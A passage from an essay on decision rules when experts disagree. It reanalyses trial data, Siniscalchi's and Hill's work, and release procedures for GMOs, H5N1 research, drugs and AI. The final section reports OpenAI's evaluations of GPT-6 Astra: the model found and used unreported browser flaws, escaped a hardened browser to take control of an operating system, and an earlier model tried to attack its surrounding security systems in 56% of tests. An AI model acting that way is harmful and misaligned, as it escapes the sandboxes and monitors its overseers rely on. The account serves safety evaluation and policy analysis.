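$$\frac{99-1}{2} = 49 \ \text{ for the new treatment and } \ \frac{550-450}{2} = 50 \ \text{ for the usual one.}$$

The researcher must therefore choose the usual treatment, although its recovery rate in the trial was 44 percentage points lower, with a standard error of about 2 points. A fair coin will almost never split the patients so unevenly, so a mistake in this case hardly affects the rule's average performance, but that gives little reassurance to a researcher who already has these results.

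The paper also works out what she would have to believe to defend her choice. A rule of this kind is best for someone who starts with the least helpful beliefs, meaning those an opponent would pick to make her task as hard as possible. In this example, someone with those beliefs is certain that the two recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, whatever the trial shows. That is very hard to accept when the estimated difference is 44 points.

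An agency that relies on studies from elsewhere can face the same problem. Suppose a policy's benefit at home may differ by up to 2 from its benefit in the first study's population, and by up to 1 from its benefit in the second's. Each study's estimate has a standard error of 1. The minimax-regret rule then ignores the first study, so if that study finds a benefit of 5 and the second finds −0.05, the agency must reject the policy. Yet subtracting 1.96 from the first estimate for chance and 2 for the difference between populations still leaves a benefit of about 1.

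These numbers are invented, but milder conflicts appear in real data. The paper reanalyses an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues in which 500 Saudi men could sign their wives up for a job-matching service. The experimenters told half of the men how many others supported women working outside the home, and sign-ups rose from 23.5% to 32%. In one subgroup, 23% of the 30 informed men signed up, compared with 6% of the 16 uninformed men. A conventional one-sided test favours informing such men ($p = 0.041$), but the minimax-regret rule doesn't. Eighteen subgroups show this conflict, although some overlap and 16 pass the test only at the looser 10% level.

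A conflict between a plan and a later judgement therefore doesn't show which is mistaken. In the case of the 1,100 patients, the plan looks wrong. In the insect case, both advisers thought beforehand that withholding after either count would be the mistake.

The paper proposes two criteria under which the plan and the later judgement can't clash. Under the first, the decision maker gives each possible result $z$ a single probability $\mu(z)$. She also decides which set $Q_z$ of probability distributions she will take into account after that result. She then chooses the plan $\delta$ with the highest average worst case:

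$$\sum_z \mu(z)\, \min_{P \in Q_z} E_P[u(\delta(z))].$$

The second criterion works in the same way but minimises the average of the largest expected regrets. In both, the decision maker already judges each result separately, by the method she will use once it arrives, so she will have no reason to change her plan. The set $Q_z$ could be, for example, a confidence interval calculated from the data instead of a set derived by Bayes' rule. She needs probabilities for the results, but these may be easier to supply than probabilities for the underlying facts. An agency that has run many field trials may know how often large catches occur without knowing how often the insects do harm.

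For the insect, A and B agree that each count has a probability of one half. The worst case for release is −0.2 after either count, so under the first criterion the regulator refuses the release at once and loses the 0.4, as she did with the enlarged panel. The second criterion measures regret against the choice of someone who knew all the facts, whereas the regret rule in the earlier examples measured it against what each expert considered best. After either count, the alarmed adviser sees a 20% chance of regretting a release by 5, an expected regret of 1, and the other adviser is certain that withholding would forgo a benefit of 1. The two options therefore tie, and the regulator would release the insect if the damage it might do were slightly smaller.

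### Planning around the next ruling

A regulator who can't commit to her future rulings can still take them into account. Economists call this *consistent planning*. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, builds on the economist Robert Strotz, who in the 1950s described a person choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". Consistent planning keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency.

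If the count is unavoidable, withholding is the only plan the insect regulator will follow, so she refuses the release at once. She would reach the same verdict with the enlarged panel, but here she does so without relying on opinions that nobody holds. She can tell the company that both advisers favour release today and that she expects to lose their agreement as soon as the traps are in.

Planning of this kind can lower the payoff a player is able to guarantee. Siniscalchi describes an urn with 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. A player chooses between two tickets. The safe ticket pays ½ on amber or blue and 1 on green. The second also pays 1 on green, but if the ball isn't green, she is told so and then bets on amber or blue for a prize of 1. If she took the second ticket and bet on blue, her chance of winning would be 2/3. But once green is ruled out,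 there may be no blue balls, so under the worst-case rule she would bet on amber. Her worst-case chance of winning with amber or green is only 1/3. She foresees this and takes the safe ticket, whose worst case is 1/2. She would pay up to 1/6, the difference between 2/3 and 1/2, for a version of the second ticket without the option to bet on amber.

Siniscalchi takes this to show that the player wants commitment and doesn't object to information. Testing whether the insect regulator dislikes information in itself would require offering her the count together with a binding choice among all four plans. She could still release or withhold whatever the count, and she would have two further plans to choose from, so the count couldn't leave her worse off. It wouldn't help her here either, because releasing whatever the count would still have the highest worst case. She pays to avoid the count because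 of the second ruling she would make after seeing it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this defence. They accept that a smoker may sensibly flush away his cigarettes, because he can't reason himself out of an addiction, and that a player in a game may restrict her own choices to influence an opponent. But they argue that a way of handling uncertainty is a mental tool, which someone who dislikes its consequences can replace. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study the preferences people still have after they have thought matters through. If those preferences conflict over time, he argues, a critic who calls the person irrational is only expressing his own taste for consistency.

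Siniscalchi's answer is more persuasive for an agency than for an individual. Nobody is stuck with a decision rule the way a smoker is stuck with a craving, so an official who finds that her rule makes her pay to cancel tests has good reason to ask for a different one. But if a successor will make the second ruling, she can't reason him out of the worst-case rule. She is then in much the same position as a player facing an opponent, and even Al-Najjar and Weinstein would let her bind him.

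Consistent planning is easy to adopt because it needs no outside enforcement. But it gives a regulator an incentive to cancel the count or act before it, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether she was doing so for the sake of consistent planning or to protect the company. Other people, such as a neighbouring farmer, may also need to know how many insects the traps caught, whatever the regulator does with the number.

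### Letting the reversal happen

The regulator could also let the reversal happen and defend each ruling separately. She could argue that the first was provably right, and that the second was a cautious choice nobody could show to be wrong.

This defence requires consistency only in the judgements that all the experts share, and the proof by Ghirardato and co-authors mentioned earlier shows that expert-by-expert updating provides it. After the count, the regulator no longer has a provable case for release, but she never has a provable case against it. Her choice changes in a situation where reasonable people could choose differently.

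The argument works fairly well for the lockdown example, where the government changed course after only one of the possible results, and by then some of its experts were nearly certain the virus was deadly.

It works less well for a reversal that is certain in advance. Anyone can prove from the regulator's own advisers' figures that withholding after a small catch and withholding after a large one make a bad plan together, even though nobody can prove that either decision is wrong by itself. This approach needs no enforcement and lets her react freely to bad news, but as a result the company can't rely on an approval that she expects to withdraw.

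### Which results the regulator expects

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict depends on a hidden assumption. In his main example, an investor is considering a company that is testing a drug. She knows the drug has a 1/3 chance of regular performance but has no idea how the other 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. Like most people with Ellsberg's urn, she prefers an asset that pays on "good or bad" to one that pays on "regular or bad", and an asset that pays only on "regular" to one that pays only on "good".

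Now suppose the company will announce whether the performance was bad. If it was bad, the two assets in each pair pay the same. If it wasn't, each pair becomes a choice between "regular" and "good", so a consistent investor can't prefer "good" in the first pair and "regular" in the second. Critics conclude that her original preferences were irrational.

Hill objects that dynamic consistency concerns plans, and people plan only for the possibilities they have in mind. The investor may think the company could publish its full results, reveal only whether performance was good, or say nothing. Her choice between two assets is then more than a plan for the news that performance wasn't bad, so the critics can no longer derive a contradiction.

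Suppose the insect regulator thinks a storm might wash the traps away. She now has to plan for a small catch, a large catch and no count. She would still release the insects if there were no count, so her approval today agrees with one of the rulings she has planned. This answers the formal objection but does little about the practical problem, because if the chance of a storm is 1%, she will still withdraw her approval 99 times out of 100.

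If the regulator is certain that the count will take place, Hill's theory doesn't protect her original verdict. He proves that a decision maker who is consistent in his sense and expects exactly the results in the theorist's model must have a rectangular set of beliefs. That set brings back the composite opinions, and with them the refusal to release. Hill's argument is therefore more useful to a private investor, whose expectations nobody else can see, than to an agency that has published its timetable.

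His account of information is more useful to a regulator. He shows that a decision maker who is consistent in his sense turns information down only if accepting it would spoil other information she expected to receive. If emptying the traps early would disturb the plot and ruin a longer study that both advisers would interpret in the same way, the regulator could refuse the early count and still be consistent.

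### What people do when the odds become unclear

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, came very close to creating a sure reversal in a Rotterdam laboratory. A participant filled a bag with 200 numbered cards, 66 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in a proportion the other participants didn't know. Each colour had as many odd cards as even ones. The subjects chose one colour to bet on if the winning card was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of €10. The experimenters then revealed whether the card was odd or even and let the subjects choose again.

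| Bet | Chance of winning beforehand | If the card is odd | If the card is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red either way | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Blue if odd, yellow if even | 33.5% | 1% to 67% | 0% to 66% |

The split bet in the second row has a known chance of winning at first, because every blue card missing from the odd half means an extra yellow one in the even half. Once the subjects learn whether the card is odd or even, they know only that the chance lies somewhere in a wide range. Someone who follows the worst-case rule should therefore choose a split bet before learning this and switch to red afterward, whether the card is odd or even.

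In a separate task, 51 of the 157 subjects avoided unknown odds and 66 were neutral about them. Twenty-two of the 51 began with a split bet. Of these, 17 switched to red and four kept to their plan. Among the neutral subjects who began with a split bet, two switched to red.

Among subjects who avoided unknown odds, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. For neutral subjects, both figures were 21%. These totals overstate how consistent people were, because 43 subjects initially bet on red both ways, although a split bet had a slightly better chance of winning. Any of them who then stayed with red passed the test of dynamic consistency. If such choices don't count as consistent, only about 18% of the subjects who avoided unknown odds kept to their plans. That is close to the 14.5% in an earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, in which subjects only imagined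 receiving the information.

The subjects in Rotterdam didn't know that they would receive a hint and choose again. The experiment therefore shows that people reverse their choices when the odds become unclear, but not whether they would have foreseen the reversal, planned around it or paid to avoid the hint. The stakes were also tiny, since choosing red instead of a split bet cost about 5 cents on average. Each subject saw only one kind of card, so Bleichrodt and colleagues had to infer that people would have done the same with the other kind. That seems reasonable, because 51% chose red after "odd" and 46% after "even".

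Even a much larger experiment couldn't settle whether the reversal is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that people often judge an event to be less likely than one of its own parts, which is a mistake however many people make it. They cite an experiment by Charness, Karni and Levin in which fewer people made this mistake when they could earn a little money or talk to one another. Experimenters could test reversals in a similar way by showing people that their two choices conflict and letting them revise either one, a step the Rotterdam experiment didn't include. If most people dropped the later choice, that would give Al-Najjar and Weinstein some support, but if most understood the conflict and kept both choices, that would support Siniscalchi.

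The results do bear on whether a remedy would work. Only four of 22 people kept to their first decision by resolve alone, even though changing their minds gained them nothing by their own earlier judgement. A regulator whose plan depends on ignoring an alarmed adviser will probably need a licence she can't revoke or somebody else to carry out the plan.

Why people switch also matters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people avoid unknown odds because in everyday life an opponent often controls them, and that they carry this habit over to laboratory urns, where nobody does. Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to remove such suspicions by letting subjects choose their own colours and telling them that the person filling the bag didn't know how its contents would affect their winnings. A regulator can't always assume that her advisers don't know how their advice will affect her. If B works for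 a rival company, her distrust of a panel that splits after the count may be sensible, but then she has more reason to look into B's interests than to adopt his figure as the worst case.

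## How real release procedures treat disagreement and interim results

Agencies seldom collect probabilities from their advisers, so none of them literally applies the worst-case rule or the unanimity rule. They still have to decide whose judgement counts, how much agreement they need, and what to do when a new result arrives. The table shows how they did this for engineered organisms, risky research and medicines. It also includes two cases from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a public statement and one company's release of a model.

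| Procedure | Whose judgement counts | Agreement needed | If it is missing | How new results enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU market approval of engineered organisms | Scientific advisers, then member states | Qualified majority of states | European Commission decides | Field tests come first |
| US review of bird flu papers | Advisory board | Majority, in practice | Government and journals decide anyway | Government asks for a second review |
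| US approval of medicines | Trial monitors, then advisers | A fixed statistical boundary, then a vote | Trial continues; agency decides | At looks planned in advance |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | "Broad" consensus and "strong" support | Prohibition stays | Not specified |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra | The company | None announced | Company decides | Through the company's evaluations |

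### Engineered organisms, one step at a time

The insect example most closely resembles the European Union's Directive 2001/18/EC, which covers the release of genetically modified organisms. Its preamble, published on EUR-Lex, sets out a "step by step" principle. Developers gradually reduce containment and enlarge the release, taking each step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that they can. No such organism may go on the market without satisfactory field testing in ecosystems that its use could affect.

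A regulator who followed this principle would at first approve only the field trial. She would rule on the full release after the trap count, so she would have no earlier approval to withdraw. But A and B would still disagree whatever the count was, and if she then decided based on the worst case, she would withhold the release either way. Staging would keep her from contradicting herself in public, but she would still forgo the benefit that both advisers expected. Staging works much better when the advisers agree on what each result would mean.

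The principle also doesn't specify who has to be satisfied. For a research trial, the country where it takes place decides. For market approval, a company applies through one country, and the others may object. If an objection stands, the EU's food safety authority gives a scientific opinion and representatives of the member states vote on the Commission's draft decision. The vote is settled by a qualified majority for or against, which now means 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population. If neither side has one, the states vote again in an appeal committee, and if that vote is also deadlocked, the Commission may decide alone.

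Deadlock among member states has been normal. In a 2015 review, the European Commission acknowledged that it had adopted authorisations without a supporting opinion from the member states' committee since a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food and feed took effect. In February 2014, the governments considered whether to allow the cultivation of maize 1507, an insect-resistant crop. Nineteen of the 28 opposed it, five supported it and four abstained, but the opposition fell short of a qualified majority. The rules left the decision to the Commission, which didn't authorise the crop.

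Approvals have also stopped completely while governments disagreed. *Division of Powers between the EU and the Member States*, written shortly before the directive took effect in October 2002, reports that the EU had approved no new genetically modified organism for its market since 1998. Approvals resumed in 2004 although governments were still divided, largely because the Commission had become willing to act without their agreement.

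A split among EU governments passes the decision to another body, so the member states' vote is not a veto. Under Bewley's inertia, a split would instead keep the status quo in force. Governments also aren't experts in the theory's sense. A minister may vote against a crop because voters dislike it, even if her own scientists consider it harmless, so the nineteen votes against maize 1507 aren't nineteen high estimates of harm. Since 2015, EU law has openly allowed for such motives by letting a country restrict cultivation on its own territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy.

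European institutions treat scientific disagreement as a reason for care. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar note that the European Commission lists it as a source of uncertainty about risk, alongside missing evidence and causes that nobody can establish. They also sort versions of the precautionary principle by strength. A strong version requires protective measures, usually a ban, whenever severe damage is possible, regardless of cost. A moderate version, the most common kind in legal texts, makes possible severe and irreversible damage a reason to act but doesn't specify the action. An agency that follows a moderate version still needs another way to decide what to do when its experts disagree.

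Results keep arriving after approval. A consent under the directive lasts at most ten years, the company has to monitor its product, and a government may provisionally restrict the product at home if new information gives detailed grounds for thinking it dangerous. A restriction after bad news doesn't show that the government would also have restricted the product after good news, and calling the restriction a sure reversal would require evidence about both cases.

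### Two verdicts on the bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice on two unpublished papers. Both described how to alter H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for influenza in people. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo had submitted the other to *Nature*. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power to stop or change either paper.

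NSABB's members worked on the question for five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of a 2012 *Nature* article. On 21 November they recommended redaction, under which the journals would print the conclusions but only approved scientists and health officials would see the methods and data. Board members later described this recommendation as unanimous in an article in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Four months after recommending redaction, the board met again and gave different advice, which it set out in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

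| Review | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Redact (unanimous) | Redact (unanimous) |
| March 2012 | Publish in full (unanimous) | Publish after scientific clarifications (12 to 6) |

Before the board reversed its recommendation, both authors had revised their papers and explained that the altered viruses didn't necessarily kill ferrets, which not everyone had understood. The board also saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field, and the majority thought these data made knowledge of the mutations more useful to people watching for a pandemic. Members also received a classified security briefing. Officially, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the additional information "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation".

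The board's options had also narrowed to recommending publication or recommending against it. In February, 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva read both versions of the papers and agreed that redaction wasn't viable. Nobody had a practical way to share the details with the right people and keep them secret from everyone else, and some participants thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts anyway. In March, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told the board that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws made a quick system of selective release impossible.

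Losing redaction as an option could by itself have split the vote. Suppose one member values redaction at 2, full publication at 1 and suppression at 0, while another values them at 2, −1 and 0. In November both vote for redaction. Once redaction is impossible, the first votes to publish and the second votes against, although neither has changed her mind. Something like this probably happened to some members. Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several colleagues said afterwards that controlled access would still have been their first choice. Kenneth Berns, another member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that members switched partly because redaction could not be made to work.

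But members also disagreed about the science. The majority thought Fouchier's mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air. The minority thought the altered viruses appeared to be as pathogenic as the parent strain, and that the paper could therefore soon help somebody do harm. They also doubted that the benefits would come quickly, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths and attention to the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. Both sides had read the same manuscript and heard the same presentations, just as A and B see the same traps.

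If the government had required a unanimous vote for publication, Kawaoka's paper would have appeared in full and Fouchier's would not. The worst-case rule could have supported either publishing or withholding Fouchier's paper. The six dissenters feared misuse if it was published, but members also worried that if it was withheld, countries with H5N1 outbreaks would accuse the United States of hiding health information and would cooperate less on surveillance. The board published no probabilities or utilities for these harms, so there is no way to tell which option had the less harmful worst case.

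The change of advice wasn't a sure reversal, either. In November nobody had listed the possible results of a second review, and the later choice was between different options. The opposite news would probably have led to the opposite advice, because even the majority warned against publishing details that would enable a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. The order was also the reverse of the insect regulator's. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, liked to say "You can't unring a bell". The board could relax its advice later because it had started with redaction, whereas it couldn't have taken back a published paper.

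The theory also assumes that nobody steers what the advisers hear. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes a leaked letter in which Osterholm wrote that officials had designed the March meeting to produce its outcome, with speakers whose own research depended on that outcome and a security briefing he called useless. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports the response from Amy Patterson of the NIH. She rejected the accusation, saying that the board had judged revised papers rather than reconsidering the originals, and that Osterholm hadn't commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

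That dispute is hard to settle from outside, but there was a real conflict of interest, because the NIH had funded the research, ran the board and funded some of its members. Michael Imperiale, who voted to publish both papers, admitted he had thought about biting the hand that fed them, though he said he had followed his conscience. Ehrlich (2014), another board member, proposes in *H5N1* an independent presidential commission in which a funding agency would have only a limited say over research it had paid for.

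The board did not make the final decision. Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary agreed with the board, and added that the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Medicines and boundaries fixed in advance

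Drug developers handle interim results in a more disciplined way. In a *group-sequential trial*, statisticians examine the data at several planned points and may stop early if the treatment is clearly working. At each look they calculate $z$, the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by its standard error. For a drug with no effect, $z$ falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time at any single look, the usual limit for false positives. But a team that looked five times and stopped whenever $z$ went outside ±1.96 would declare such a drug effective or harmful about 14% of the time.

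Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. For five equally spaced looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the boundary at look $k$ is

$$z_k = 2.04\,\sqrt{5/k}.$$

| Look | Share of the data | Stop if $z$ is beyond ± | Equivalent two-sided $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
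| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The early boundaries are strict. At the first look, the observed difference must be five times as large as at the last, because small samples often produce large differences by chance. A team that finds $z = 2.3$ at the third look continues the trial, even though the same value from an ordinary trial of that size would count as significant.

This plan is fully contingent, because the team writes down what it will do after every possible value of $z$ before the first patient enrols. It also breaks the condition that only outcomes still possible should count. If two trials finish with identical data and $z = 2.00$, one that planned a single look has succeeded because its threshold is 1.96, while one that planned five looks has failed because its threshold is 2.04. The second team faces a stricter threshold because it could have stopped early, even though it never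 did. A single expert updating by Bayes' rule would treat the two sets of data alike, since the number of looks is not evidence about the drug.

Most statisticians accept this because a pre-set boundary keeps a sponsor from checking the results until they look favourable by chance. The boundary works because everybody agrees beforehand which results favour the drug, such as more recoveries, but it doesn't resolve disagreement among experts. A and B could agree on a boundary for the trap count and still dispute whether crossing it was a reason to release the insect or to keep it in the laboratory.

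People also keep some discretion. An independent committee of clinicians and statisticians usually sees the interim data and advises the sponsor, and it may recommend continuing past a boundary to learn more about side effects. After the trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may put questions to an advisory committee, whose members' votes don't bind the agency.

Two studies have measured how often the FDA departs from its advisers' recommendations. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, looked at drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The agency disagreed with its advisers 22% of the time, and was stricter than they were in three-quarters of those cases. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved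 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote, but it also approved about a third of those its advisers had voted against. The agency looks stricter than its committees in the first study and more lenient in the second, but the studies cover different products and years, so neither establishes a general pattern. The FDA overruled its advisers about a fifth of the time in the first study and an eighth in the second, so it neither gives them a veto nor simply follows the majority vote.

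The case of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows that a company can depart from its trial plan and a regulator can approve a drug despite an unfavourable advisory vote. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because a planned interim analysis predicted that they would fail. More data had come in by then, and the fuller set showed a benefit in one trial but not the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked eleven advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency still approved the drug in June 2021, because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain and the agency judged this reasonably likely to help patients. It hadn't asked the committee whether plaque clearance could justify approval. Biogen departed from its plan after seeing a benefit in one trial, and it would have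 had no reason to revive the drug if the extra data had been bad.

### A consensus condition for superintelligence

The theory's unanimity rule most closely resembles a public appeal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation, launched a Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives its one-sentence text. The signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift it only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and stay in control.

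This resembles inertia with prohibition as the status quo. A government would keep the ban while experts disagreed and lift it when they agreed. But "broad" consensus is less than unanimity, and the signatories don't define it or say which scientists would count. They also add the public as a second panel, though in the theory the public has no vote on the facts. Prohibition wasn't the status quo when they signed, so somebody would first have to introduce it, and the statement doesn't make that step depend on a scientific consensus. Instead, the institute supports that step with a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% favoured unregulated development.

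Critics focused on what the condition would mean in practice. thezvi, a signatory, collects the exchange and defends the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought that only a global body with dangerous powers could enforce such a ban. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had opposed superintelligence forever. The "until proven safe" part worried him because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Sriram Krishnan agreed with him and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

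Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was surprised because he had read the clause as a concession to people like Ball. Scott Alexander, a writer, argued that people can usefully declare a shared aim before anyone has drafted the rules. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, drew a comparison with child labour, which he said campaigners were right to oppose before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

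Ball's point about research is the strongest of these objections, as the insect example helps show. Under the EU's step-by-step principle, a developer may run a small trial to produce the evidence for a larger release. If a ban also covered the trial, advisers who disagreed at the start might never see evidence that could bring them to agree. Supporters can reply that researchers may study control and safety with weaker systems, and thezvi reads the statement as not restricting ordinary AI. But experts also dispute how much researchers can learn about superintelligence from weaker systems. Critics with the opposite concern could add that no trial is safe when the first failure may be irreversible.

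In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since drafted a treaty to show what a prohibition might look like. It would forbid training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Several existing models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$. The treaty would also restrict research that moves towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

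Scher and colleagues' treaty puts an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. So in the most detailed version of the proposal, the two governments that hold the power would govern the restrictions, and scientific consensus would matter only as far as it persuaded them. Scher and colleagues also argue for acting now, without waiting for agreement about the danger. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task, and they consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. A single expert who thought extinction as bad as they do would reach the same conclusion by expected utility, without a special rule for divided panels.

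The statement doesn't cover a consensus that forms and later breaks down. If new evidence divided the scientists after a government had lifted the ban, the government could reinstate it, but that would help only if nobody had yet built a system they couldn't control.

### One company's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026 without a panel vote. The company tested the model against thresholds it had written and made the decision itself. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

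On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It based this on internal tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and added monitoring for risky behaviour throughout training and testing.

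OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which had earlier been in doubt. OpenAI had gathered more evidence in the meantime. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones in the software that runs code in web browsers. During that test, the model found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In other assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of an operating system. OpenAI still considered its safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber functions initially limited to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

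The August step partly resembles the worst-case rule, because OpenAI acted on the more alarming classification before anyone had established it, much as the insect regulator acts on B's figure after a small catch. But applying the rule requires expected values for releasing and for withholding, and OpenAI published neither. Its threshold is based on what a model can do, and estimating the harm from release also requires assumptions about attackers and safeguards. OpenAI also didn't report how much its experts disagreed, so an outsider can't tell whether "cannot rule out" meant that they were split or that they all shared the same doubt.

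OpenAI held back parts of the work when the danger was uncertain, then released the model 27 days later, when it had concluded that the danger was real. This seems perverse at first. A suspicious reader might even think the hold was sure to be reversed whatever the result, because the company had released earlier models at the lower High level and would presumably have released this one after a reassuring result too.

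But the September decision didn't reverse the August one, because the two were about different things. In August OpenAI paused activities that lacked certain controls, without ruling out a later release of Astra. By September it was considering a model with more safeguards and narrower access. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests in a set of attempts to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of them without production safeguards, and Astra in none.

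These figures come from the company that wanted to sell the model. A refusal rate of 91.5% also means that the model didn't refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. That could add outside judgement, but the company didn't give those testers a vote or a veto in either announcement.

Its plan for access looks more like the EU's staged releases, in that a few testers would use the advanced cyber functions first, and then a wider group of defenders would through a programme called Daybreak Blue. But *Path to Astra* didn't tie the wider access to a particular result from the first group, whereas the EU principle requires a good evaluation of each step before the next. On 22 September, OpenAI added new results from updated alignment tests to the system card, its technical safety account of the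 model (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it added an appendix on a new use of GPT-6 Astra, running always-on agents called "dots".
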